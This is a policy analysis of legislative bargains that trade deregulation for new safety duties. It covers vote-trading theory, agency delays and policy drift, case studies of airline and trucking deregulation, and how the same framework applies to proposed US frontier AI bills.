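# Trading deregulation for safety rules: the record in emerging technologies and the case of frontier AI

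## What these bargains are and how to tell whether one worked

A deregulation-for-safety bargain is a package of law that frees firms from some rules and places a targeted safety duty on them. In the deregulatory part, called the relief, the legislature removes, narrows, speeds up or suspends a rule. The safety duty is a new obligation meant to prevent harm or bring it to light, such as testing a product, reporting accidents or carrying insurance. Congress has passed packages roughly like this for airlines, medicines, pesticides and private spaceflight, and since 2025 its members have drafted several for artificial intelligence.

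Two congressional drafts from 2026 would override state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House put forward a bill that would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws. In exchange, AI firms would owe a duty of care and the federal government could block a model it judged unsafe, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

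### Where the category ends

Plain deregulation gives relief without imposing a safety duty in return. One example is the moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that it would have removed nearly all state rules aimed at AI without replacing them. To count as a bargain, a package must itself create or strengthen a safety duty. Existing safety rules that it leaves in place don't count, because nearly every deregulatory law leaves some, and almost any deregulation would then qualify. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut back control of fares and routes, but Bullock points out that states kept their rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences.

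Some safety laws include no concession. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it lifts no existing rule in exchange. Developers can meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, once the state has designated one. This spares them duplicate paperwork without reducing what they must report.

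Legislatures also bundle largely unrelated items. The June 2026 House draft would extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, as GovTech noted in *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and a member could support that extension without caring about AI. In a bargain, relief and duty concern the same industry, and each side accepts one half to get the other. Calling a bill a bargain is therefore partly a claim about motive, and the evidence for motive is often thin. Successive drafts help, as do cases where one half was dropped from a bill and the supporters of that half then stopped backing the bill.

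### Prices, safety and paying for harm

Economic regulation controls prices, routes, entry to a market or the structure of an industry. The GW Regulatory Studies Center links it to market power in its classification of regulatory forms. Economists call rules on health, safety, security and the environment social regulation. These rules deal with harm to third parties and with things buyers cannot find out for themselves. A legislature can loosen control of prices while tightening control of hazards, as several of the older bargains did.

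Established companies do not always welcome deregulation of their industry, because price and entry controls can shield them from rivals. The *Economic Report of the President* (1992) observed in its chapter *Competitive Forces and Regulation* that an inefficient regulated company will probably resist reform. It therefore helps to check who wanted deregulation in each case.

Safety law can act before a product reaches anyone or after it has hurt someone. Under an approval system, a firm must satisfy an agency before it can sell, as drug makers do with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under liability, the firm can sell without approval but pays damages if a court holds it responsible for harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between them: whether the firm or the authority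 knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability is weak where the damage could exceed everything a company owns or where nobody can trace an injury to its source, and approval is weak where the agency understands the product less well than its maker does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A bargain that limits lawsuits in return for a regulatory duty therefore gives up one of two instruments that offset each other's weaknesses, and the new duty has to make up for that loss before it adds any protection. A safe harbour is a milder version, in which a firm escapes liability or penalties only if it meets a stated standard.

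### Federal law over state law

Much of the relief in American bargains comes from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) traces this power to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and distinguishes express from implied preemption. Congress may displace state law explicitly, or courts may infer displacement because federal rules fill a whole field or because a state law conflicts with federal law. Courts may draw that inference even when a statute has an express preemption clause, so a package can displace more state law than that clause covers.

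A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling is one they may not. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that the two have different institutional effects. With a floor, states and courts can add protection, which can make up for a federal standard that was too weak or has gone out of date. A ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time. Its defenders value the certainty it gives manufacturers about what the law requires, but any error lasts until that institution corrects it. Buzbee (2009) reported that ceilings had up to then been far less common than floors. In the AI debate, the law firm Reed Smith, in *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*, describes Senator Blackburn's bill as a floor and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 as closer to a ceiling.

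Preemption also varies in breadth. Bullock recommends keeping it close to one-to-one, so that a federal law on AI whistleblowers and transparency would displace only state laws on those subjects. Preemption tends to come with federal rules partly for a constitutional reason. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) says the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

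Duke University's one-page guide to preemption clauses (2022) defines a sunset as the automatic repeal of a section or of a whole law. If the deregulation in a bargain expires, the industry has to ask for it again, but if only the safety rules expire, the industry can wait for them to lapse and keep the deregulation.

In the AI proposals, the duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each bill defines the term differently. California counts a developer as "frontier" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a frontier safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"),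 an account of how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction or escapes its developer's control.

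### The political tests

The first things to check are whether the package became law and with what majority, because a bargain can fail before it has any effect on safety. Progress short of enactment means little. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The majority matters partly because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. In late 2025, by Bullock's count, Republicans would have needed seven Democrats. The majority also gives a rough idea of who regards the law as theirs and might defend it later. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that the major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan, joining people who wanted regulation with an industry that feared many state rules more than one federal rule. The 2025 moratorium had no such coalition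 behind it when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill.

After a bargain becomes law, the test is whether both the safety rules and the deregulation survive. Each needs to be checked separately because they face different risks. A court may strike down one and leave the other in place. A later Congress can keep a safety duty in law but refuse to fund inspectors, and a new administration can decline to enforce it. Deregulation is usually more durable because a repealed rule needs no funding to stay repealed. A federal limit on state law is a partial exception, since companies may have to defend its scope in court for years.

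### The substantive tests

A statutory duty protects nobody until someone carries it out, and agencies are late often enough that timeliness needs its own test. Gersen and O'Connell, cited in Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025), found that agencies finished actions an average of 386 days after the deadline Congress had set, and significant actions an average of 508 days after it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed its deadline on 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act.

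Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, took a wider sample and estimated that between 1995 and 2014 agencies met 46 to 51 per cent of the deadlines in statutes, against nearly 80 per cent of those that courts had imposed. These numbers are rough because only about 2,700 of some 4,320 statutory deadlines had usable compliance records, the agencies themselves reported the due dates, and Atherley generously counted interim rules as finished ones. The gap is still large, and he attributes part of it to enforcement. Often nobody has standing to sue over a missed statutory deadline, and when someone does, the court weighs whether the delay was reasonable.

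Agencies can miss a deadline without acting in bad faith. After the financial crisis, Congress told agencies to write more than 400 rules within one year under the Dodd-Frank Act. Wu reports that they had written 224 by May 2023. The one-year deadline was probably impossible to meet.

Relief often begins the day the law takes effect, while a duty may not apply until an agency writes the rule. During this timing gap, the industry has its half of the bargain but the public does not. Drafters can avoid the gap by imposing the duty in the law itself, as California did when it required large developers to write and follow a framework. They can also grant relief only after a firm shows that it meets the duty.

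The next test is whether harm changed, measured in deaths, injuries, illnesses or whatever else the duty was meant to reduce. Compliance is a poor substitute for this measure, since a company can file every report on time and be no safer. For rare disasters, even the harm record is weak evidence. Suppose a technology carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a new duty cuts that to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82 per cent without the duty (0.98 to the tenth power) and about 90 per cent with it, so we could hardly tell from one such decade whether the duty had halved the risk or done nothing.

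### Compared with what?

The hardest test is comparing the result with what would otherwise have happened. A federal law usually reaches every firm at once, which leaves no control group. Comparing the years before and after can mislead, because accident rates may have been falling already and legislatures often act just after a bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. The verdict also depends on the alternative chosen, since the package might look good against no law at all but poor against the same duty passed alone, or against the rules that states would have written had Congress left them free.

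Preemption makes this worse because, once a ceiling is in force, researchers can no longer compare states with different rules. Bullock argues that if states may not regulate, nobody learns from experience which of their rules help and which are merely a burden.

The choice of cases creates a further bias. A bargain that became law leaves a statute, hearings, court decisions and often an official evaluation, whereas one that collapsed in negotiation may leave only a press report or an unpublished draft. This affects even careful histories. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that major preemption laws were typically bipartisan, but calculating the odds that a bipartisan proposal will pass would also require a count of those that died, and nobody seems to have a complete one. Evidence about how duties fared after enactment may instead overrepresent failures, because missed deadlines attract lawsuits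 and audits while work done on time attracts little notice.

### The main cases

The packages below include bills and drafts as well as enacted laws. Some of the duties apply to firms only after an agency reviews a product or writes a rule.

| Date | Package | Relief | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Price-Anderson Act (nuclear power) | Cap on liability for a reactor accident | Compulsory insurance for operators |
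| 1978 | Airline Deregulation Act | Freedom over fares and routes | Safety standards for commuter airlines closer to those for large carriers |
| 1980 | Motor Carrier Act (trucking) | Easier entry and freer rates | Minimum liability insurance |
| 1986 | National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act | Limits on lawsuits against manufacturers | Records and reports of adverse events |
| 1990 | Nutrition Labeling and Education Act | One national label in place of state versions | Compulsory nutrition information |
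| 1992 | Prescription Drug User Fee Act; FDA accelerated approval rule | Faster review; approval on early evidence | Company fees; trials after approval |
| 1996 | Telecommunications Act | Entry to local, long-distance and cable markets | Connection to rivals' networks; support for universal service |
| 1996 | Food Quality Protection Act (pesticides) | National residue limits in place of most state ones | Health-based standard with an added margin for children |
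| 2004 | Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act | Pause on most federal passenger-safety rules | Written warning of the risks to passengers |
| 2016 | Lautenberg Act (chemicals) | Limits on new state restrictions | EPA review of chemicals already on sale |
| 2017 | SELF DRIVE Act (House bill) | More exemptions from vehicle standards | Safety assessments from manufacturers |
| 2024 | ADVANCE Act (nuclear reactors) | Lower fees and quicker licensing | Existing safety review stays in force |
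| 2025 | SANDBOX Act (Senate AI bill) | Temporary waivers from federal rules | Risk disclosure and incident reports |
| 2026 | House AI draft | Three-year displacement of state laws on AI development | Audits of the largest developers twice a year |
| 2026 | Senate AI draft | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care; federal power to block unsafe models |

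## Why a package can pass when its parts cannot, and why it may not hold

Bargains like these are a form of vote trading, or logrolling. A legislator supports something she mildly dislikes in return for votes on something she cares about much more. The classic argument for it is in "Simple Majority Voting," a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Ordinary majority voting ignores how strongly people feel, so a passionate opponent's vote counts no more than a lukewarm supporter's. If the opponent offers the supporter something in exchange for a vote, both may end up better off. Trading changes the result only when the minority on an issue cares more about it than the majority does.

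Legislators can trade votes across separate bills, or put both measures in one bill and vote once. A single bill suits parties who distrust each other, because neither side can pass its own half and then vote against the other. But it guarantees only that both halves become law together. Nobody knows how common vote trades are because the legislators on both sides want to keep them secret, as Guerrero and Matter (2016) pointed out in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*. Research on whether these trades do any good therefore relies heavily on theory.

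### Costs to people outside the deal

Buchanan and Tullock were optimistic about vote trading, but their own main example shows how it can lead to overspending. A hundred farmers share a township, and each depends on a local road that only a few neighbours use. All hundred pay for every repair through their taxes. If they vote on each road separately, the township repairs nothing, because almost everyone would be paying for somebody else's road. So the farmers trade votes. Each needs 51 votes to get his own road repaired, so he agrees to support repairs for 50 others. When he decides how much repair to vote for, he counts his share of the cost of those roads. But he also pays for repairs under deals he had no part in, and the farmers who made those deals ignored his share of the cost. The township ends up spending more on roads than makes sense even for the people who live along them.

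*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed that trading votes can leave everyone worse off, including the traders. In its example, three voters face six proposals. Each proposal has one supporter who gains 3, another who gains 2, and an opponent who loses 4. Without trading, all six pass and every voter comes out 2 ahead. But any two voters can do better by helping each other block a proposal, because each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. If every pair does this, all six proposals fail and every voter ends up with 0.

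| Stage | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| A and C trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade made both traders better off by 2 and the remaining voter worse off by 6. By the end, all six proposals had failed and everyone had less than at the start. In a follow-up, Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox also holds under a unanimity rule.

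Later work has not restored the original optimism. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the theory, concludes that trading improves welfare only under restrictive assumptions. A more encouraging result is that if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome where nobody can be made better off without hurting someone else. But that outcome may differ from the one a majority would have preferred to every alternative.

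An example from Câmara and Eguia shows how much power the drafter of a bill can have. Suppose there are three measures, each worth 3 to a different one of three voters and −2 to each of the other two. Each measure fails on its own, and a bill containing all three also fails, because it would leave every voter 1 worse off. But a drafter can cut each measure in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different measures. Each bill passes by two votes to one, so all three measures become law in full and every voter ends up 1 worse off.

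### An example with three blocs

The same reasoning applies to relief and safety duties. Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size. The industry bloc wants relief, the safety bloc wants a duty, and a bloc of bystanders would lose a little from either. Suppose also that we can add up gains and losses across blocs.

| Bloc | Relief | Duty | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | +5 | −2 | +3 |
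| Safety | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Bystanders | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +2 | +2 | +4 |

Each measure fails on its own by two blocs to one, even though it would do more good than harm. The package passes by two to one, with a net gain of 4. Buchanan and Tullock had in mind cases like this, where a minority cares a lot about a measure and the majority opposing it cares much less.

Suppose the bystanders lose 6 from each half instead of 1. The other two blocs gain 3 each, so they still pass the package, but the bystanders lose 12, for a net loss of 6. The vote is the same in both versions, so a majority for a package is weak evidence that it does any good. Finding out requires looking for people who lose from the deal and had no part in negotiating it, such as consumers who relied on a state law that the package overrides.

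### What an uncertain promise is worth

The example so far assumes that the government carries out the duty. Suppose instead that relief is certain but the duty takes effect only with probability p. The safety bloc's expected gain is then −2 + 5p, which is positive only if p is greater than 0.4. The industry bloc's expected gain is 5 − 2p, so it gains 3 if the duty is certain and 5 if the duty never takes effect. Once the relief is in force, industry therefore has a reason to want the duty to fail, even if it negotiated in good faith.

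The safety bloc also has to consider what it could get without a deal. If it could win the duty alone with probability q, that route is worth 5q, and the deal is better only if −2 + 5p is greater than 5q. In other words, p has to exceed q by more than 0.4. If q is 0.2, the duty must be more than 60 per cent likely to take effect. If q is 0.6 or higher, even a perfectly reliable deal is no improvement. (For AI, q includes the chance of getting the duty from state legislatures.)

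This calculation slightly favours holding out, because a duty won alone might also go undelivered. If it faced the same risk, holding out would be worth 5pq, and with q at 0.2 the deal would be better if p were above 0.5 rather than 0.6. The case for the deal is stronger still if industry might get its relief anyway. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that relief passes later with nothing in return, and no chance of winning the duty alone. Refusing the deal then means an average loss of 1 for the safety bloc, so it should accept whenever p is above 0.2. People who want the same safety rules can therefore disagree about a deal because they expect different things to happen without it.

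Delay also reduces the value of the promise. Suppose the gains and losses build up evenly over ten years, p is 0.5, and the duty starts two years after the relief. The expected benefit of the duty falls from 2.5 to 2, which equals what the safety bloc gave up, so the bloc gains nothing from the bargain.

A one-year statutory deadline plus the average overrun of 508 days that Gersen and O'Connell found for significant agency actions comes to about 2.4 years, which is longer than the two years assumed. With that delay, the safety bloc would lose slightly. If the duty were certain to take effect eventually, the safety bloc would break even at a delay of six years.

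Legislators can change these incentives by making the relief conditional. If relief applies only while the duty does, the safety bloc and industry can each expect 3p. The safety bloc's expected payoff is then never negative, and industry benefits from a reliable duty instead of a failed one. Firms could fairly object that they would lose relief when an agency is slow, which may not be their fault.

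### Why the duty is the weaker half

Unlike most deregulation, a safety requirement often has to wait for an agency to write rules, hire staff and get a budget, and each step gives opponents another chance to weaken it.

The duties in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 depended on agencies writing rules, though the act passed largely along party lines and so was not much of a bargain. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) reports that by September 2013, 280 of the act's rulemaking deadlines had passed and agencies had missed 61 per cent of them. Some 488 companies, trade associations and other groups had reported lobbying on the law in the first quarter of 2011. Republicans in Congress also refused to raise the agencies' budgets by much, a way of weakening enforcement that the public hardly notices.

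The underlying cause is what political scientists call a commitment problem. Legislators cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep a promise. The two sides of a bargain also stop needing each other once it becomes law. In the three-bloc example, suppose the duty stalls and the safety bloc proposes a new bill to revive it. The bill would lose two to one, as it would have at the start, because it contains only the duty and the safety bloc has already given industry the vote it had to trade.

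The safety bloc's one remaining threat is to join the bystanders and repeal the relief. In a legislature with one chamber and simple majorities, that might be enough to make industry keep its side of the deal. The threat is much weaker in the United States, where a bill must pass both chambers and usually get past a filibuster and the president. Farrell (2005) observed in *Layering and Drift* that these veto points make it extremely difficult to abolish an existing programme. They make both the relief and the text of a safety duty hard to repeal, but they do not make an agency write the rules needed to implement that duty.

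McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that a legislative deal is hard to restore once an agency has departed from it, even if everyone's preferences have stayed the same and everyone can see what the agency did. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a compromise, and the agency then carries out something closer to what the president wanted. Congress could pass a bill to restore the compromise, but the president would veto it. The House or the Senate would likewise block the bill if it preferred the agency's version to the original deal. Even if all three dislike what the agency has done, they will probably not return to the same compromise, because they are now bargaining from a different starting point.

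Delayed benefits can also weaken support for a law. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, workers began paying the tax in 1937 but were not due to receive retirement benefits until 1942. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the programme lost ground to a rival form of old-age assistance that paid out immediately, until Congress brought the first benefits forward to 1940.

Congress repealed a 1988 Medicare expansion about a year after passing it. The IBM Center for The Business of Government links the repeal to protests by older people who had to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would get later. Patashnik and Zelizer put more weight on false claims that every pensioner would pay the top extra premium of $800. The explanations are compatible, since it is easier to mislead people about a programme that has charged them but not yet helped them. The timing gap in a deregulation-for-safety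 bargain puts the public in much the same position.

### Protecting the deal through procedure

Because repairs are difficult, McCubbins and colleagues argued that legislators should constrain the agency in the original law. Legislators who know what they want can write it into the statute. If the subject is too technical or changes too quickly for that, they can influence whom the agency listens to, for example by funding its own research so that it depends less on information from the companies it regulates. It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Drug makers had to show that a product was safe before selling it, whereas a regulator who wanted to keep a chemical off the market had to show that it was dangerous.

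Legislators can also make it easy for a law's beneficiaries to detect and report failures, so that members of Congress do not have to watch the agency themselves. The article compares such complaints to fire alarms. The complaints work best when the beneficiaries are organised and know when something has gone wrong. Safety duties often lack such beneficiaries, because each member of the public gains little and people rarely know which accident a rule prevented.

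Political scientists call this strategy "stacking the deck", and the evidence that it works is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested it on a reform of how Medicare pays doctors. When the agency asked for public comments on its proposed rule, as agencies normally must, it responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This is only one reform, but safety duties also tend to create organised groups that expect to lose. Patashnik and Zelizer add that the losing side can often get its own preferred procedures into a law, and that later decisions can undo the design.

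Slow procedures can also undermine this kind of bargain. McCubbins and colleagues regard them as useful because notices and hearings give the original coalition time to intervene before an agency changes anything. That makes sense if the danger is an agency abandoning a policy already in force. But if the relief has started and the duty has not, every additional hearing prolongs the period of relief alone.

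### Policy drift

Safety duties, like spending programmes, can stay in force but become ineffective, and this may be a greater danger than repeal. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a federal spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, so roughly nine in ten would survive the decade, though safety duties may differ.

The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this policy drift. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he found that most American social programmes had resisted formal cuts since the 1970s but had come to cover less of the risk people faced as the economy and families changed. Nobody had to vote for that reduction, because opponents only had to block updates. The veto points that make repeal difficult also make updating difficult.

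A safety duty can weaken over time for ordinary reasons. If a law sets a fine of $1 million and inflation runs at 3 per cent a year, the fine loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. A duty that names the products it covers can weaken faster, since companies may move on to products not on the list.

Drift can matter as much as delay. If the duty is certain and starts on time, but provides a fifth less benefit each year than the year before, its benefit to the safety bloc over ten years falls from 5 to about 2.2, and the bloc's net gain falls from 3 to about 0.2. This can happen even if the agency meets every deadline and Congress repeals nothing.

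### When companies defend the rules

Industry may have more reason to keep safety rules than this suggests. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik (2008) followed major reforms after enactment and argued that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and create new groups with a reason to defend them. Airline deregulation is one of his examples. A safety duty could last for the same reason. A company that has built a testing department and trained its staff has already paid much of the cost of complying, so repeal would save it less than it once would have. It may also want newer rivals to face the same expense. Patashnik and Zelizer note that insurers and hospitals preferred going ahead with the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to returning to the old system, even while the law's opponents were still trying to undo it.

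This seems most plausible when most of the cost is upfront. If a duty costs a company the same amount every year, or rules out a profitable product, the company still gains from weakening it. Banks spent huge sums complying with Dodd-Frank, but Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks wanted to dilute the law rather than keep it intact or repeal it. They appeared to want looser limits on some of their most profitable and riskiest investments. Companies might well defend a duty's existence while lobbying against the parts that constrain them most.

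Companies also won't reorganise around a duty unless they expect it to last, and a narrow or bitter vote makes that less likely. Patashnik and Zelizer cite work by Maltzman and Shipan, who found that the more members voted against a law, the more likely later Congresses are to amend it. This should favour a bipartisan bargain. But they also found that laws passed under divided government, when the parties most need to bargain, are less likely to survive in their original form than those passed when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

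Drafters could try to estimate all this in advance. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complained that analysts usually consider whether a policy can pass and rarely whether it will build support afterwards. Whether a safety duty lasts depends heavily on how soon companies have to start spending money on it. Until the agency writes its rules, they may not know what to build, and they have little investment to protect if someone proposes to drop the duty.

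## Opening markets while adding duties in airlines, trucking and telecommunications

Before 1978, two federal agencies regulated American airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated safety. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the board's controls and left the FAA's powers unchanged. It also added a modest safety duty. Small "commuter" airlines were likely to take over routes that the jet airlines dropped, so Congress required that commuter passengers be as safe as those on large airlines, as far as feasible.

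The FAA published stricter rules for commuter airlines two weeks before President Carter signed the act, so the new duty did not lag behind deregulation. The FAA would therefore probably have tightened the rules without any bargain.

### Airline safety after 1978

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that deaths per passenger boarding on commuter airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules on maintenance, training and equipment were meant to prevent. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) attributes more of the improvement to better aircraft. About three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines in 1978, and by 1994 about three-quarters had turboprops. Both explanations are plausible, and national figures can't separate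 the two effects.

The large airlines also kept getting safer. Rose cites an estimate that the risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Per departure, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent, more than accidents overall, even though critics had expected airlines to skimp on maintenance.

Accident rates had been falling for decades, though, so the question is whether deregulation changed the trend. Rose found that accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the 1955–77 trend, apart from a slight rise above it in 1987–90. Savage's regressions on data up to 1996 also showed no break at deregulation. But when he extended the 1960–78 trend forward, he found that accidents per departure had levelled off and ended up well above it. He attributed this to slower improvement in safety technology after the arrival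 of jets and better air traffic control, and he considered it a stretch to blame deregulation for the slowdown.

Savage also estimated how many extra deaths deregulation might have caused. He attributed 5 to 8 a year to replacing jets with commuter aircraft, about 2.5 to financially weak airlines, and 1.3 to inexperienced new airlines, or roughly 9 to 12 in total. He acknowledged that the last two figures are crude. He compared this total with 200 to 300 road deaths avoided each year because cheaper and more frequent flights persuaded some people not to drive. Another estimate of road deaths avoided was about 1,700 a year, which Rose thought implausible because it implied that most of the growth in air travel came from people switching from cars. Even a fifth of that effect would have saved more than 300 lives a year. If these estimates are roughly right, airline deregulation affected safety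 most by reducing road deaths.

### Why the safety regulator still mattered

Congress kept the FAA's rules but did not give it enough inspectors for the larger industry. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. An FAA official later admitted that routine inspections had mostly not happened while staff were busy certifying new airlines. Staffing began to recover in 1984. Savage found no sign of this in the accident record, but thought the country had been lucky that no failing airline had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s. (The FAA's oversight became controversial again decades later, after it had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing.)

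There was some reason to worry that failing airlines would be less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether the profits of 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 predicted their accidents the following year. The model controlled for the number and length of flights, airline experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and changes affecting the whole industry. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin went with about 7 per cent fewer accidents, a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link arose only because some managers were good at both profits and safety.

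Rose found the strongest link among smaller airlines and no clear link among the largest. The link was also stronger for incidents (hazards that didn't end in an accident) than for accidents. Among the smallest airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents.

These results do not show that deregulation made flying more dangerous. That would also require knowing how much deregulation reduced profits, and most of Rose's data came from before 1978. In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News's *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. Airlines doing much worse or much better than usual were safer. An inspector who watched only loss-making airlines might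 therefore miss some of the danger.

Passengers did little to punish unsafe airlines. Rose's review describes a study in which an airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent on the first trading day after a fatal crash. Crashes had almost no effect on demand before deregulation. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash may have lost 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, though that estimate comes from only 13 accidents. Competition alone would probably have been a poor substitute for the FAA.

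### Trucking and compulsory insurance

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made it easier to start a trucking company and reduced the industry's power to fix rates collectively. It also required trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance for ordinary freight, and up to $5 million for the most hazardous cargoes. The House committee called insurance "inextricably bound" to the new rules on entry, according to *Examining the Appropriateness of the Current Financial Responsibility and Security Requirements* (2014), a report by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety. The fear was that new firms would cut costs by ignoring safety rules and force careful competitors to do the same.

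The committee hoped insurers would help police the industry. The Transportation Department did not have enough staff or money to enforce its own rules. In 1979, a national commission had recommended that the minimum insurance requirement be high enough to make insurers inspect trucking firms on site, and that the government update it regularly.

The department chose to phase in the requirement, with a temporary minimum of $500,000 for ordinary freight. The full $750,000 minimum took effect in January 1985, four and a half years after Congress opened the market. Many new firms entered during those years. The number of interstate freight carriers grew from about 180,000 in 1982 to 507,000 by 2013, when almost half had a single truck.

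Congress strengthened truck safety law in other ways during the 1980s. It began paying for state roadside inspections under a 1982 law, ordered a revision of federal safety rules in 1984, and in 1986 required national standards for commercial driving licences. These laws make it harder to tell how much the insurance requirement achieved.

### Were the roads safer?

*Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988) summarised research showing that fatal truck accidents fell from 0.064 per million truck miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85. Deaths of car occupants in truck accidents, per car mile, fell by 21 per cent between 1978 and 1985. Deregulation itself may have contributed to the improvement. The old permits had often dictated a truck's route, and once hauliers could choose, they moved more traffic onto the safer interstate highways.

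Trucking firms that started in 1985 had 0.246 accidents per million miles that year, compared with 0.167 for firms that had started in 1980–81. Moses and Savage expected this gap to matter less as fewer new firms entered. In later work on 75,000 trucking firms, summarised by Northwestern University, they found that crash rates fall with firm size. An industry with so many tiny firms may therefore have more crashes than a concentrated one, even after the newcomers gain experience.

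The economist and former truck driver Michael Belzer made the best-known case against trucking deregulation in *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000). He argued that competition had forced drivers to work longer for less money in increasingly unsafe conditions. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Every Which Way but Regulated* cites his findings that deregulation cut earnings by 30 per cent and that drivers averaged more than 65 hours a week. In American Compass' *How deregulation of trucking has failed truckers—and everyone else*, he recalls that his own pay fell by about a third in 1981. According to the same article, many experienced drivers retired early or left.

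Moses and Savage, who generally favoured deregulation, reported that real wages in trucking fell by 3 per cent a year between 1980 and 1985 after rising slightly in the 1970s. It is harder to show that lower pay made the work more dangerous. Savage found in *Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation* that injury rates among trucking employees stayed very stable between 1973 and 2001. Bearth also rejected Belzer's conclusion in the trade press, in *Trucking Is No Sweatshop*.

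However, employee injury figures leave out most of the people killed. Savage's *Safety Regulation* (1999) noted that 87 per cent of the almost 5,000 people who died each year in crashes involving trucks were pedestrians or travelling in other vehicles. Tired drivers could endanger them without much effect on trucking's own injury rate. The falling rate of fatal accidents is better evidence against Belzer, but it might have fallen faster if drivers had kept their old pay and hours. Moses and Savage's *Transportation Safety in an Age of Deregulation* found little evidence that either airlines or trucking had become less safe, which is a weaker claim than saying that deregulation did no harm.

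### An insurance minimum from 1980

The government has never raised the $750,000 minimum. FMCSA (2026) calculated what the original amounts would have been in 2024 if they had kept up with inflation.

| Cargo | Legal minimum | Adjusted for general inflation | Adjusted for medical inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary freight | $750,000 | $2.2 million | $3.7 million |
| Oil and some other hazardous materials | $1 million | $2.9 million | $5.0 million |
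| Other hazardous materials | $5 million | $14.6 million | $24.8 million |

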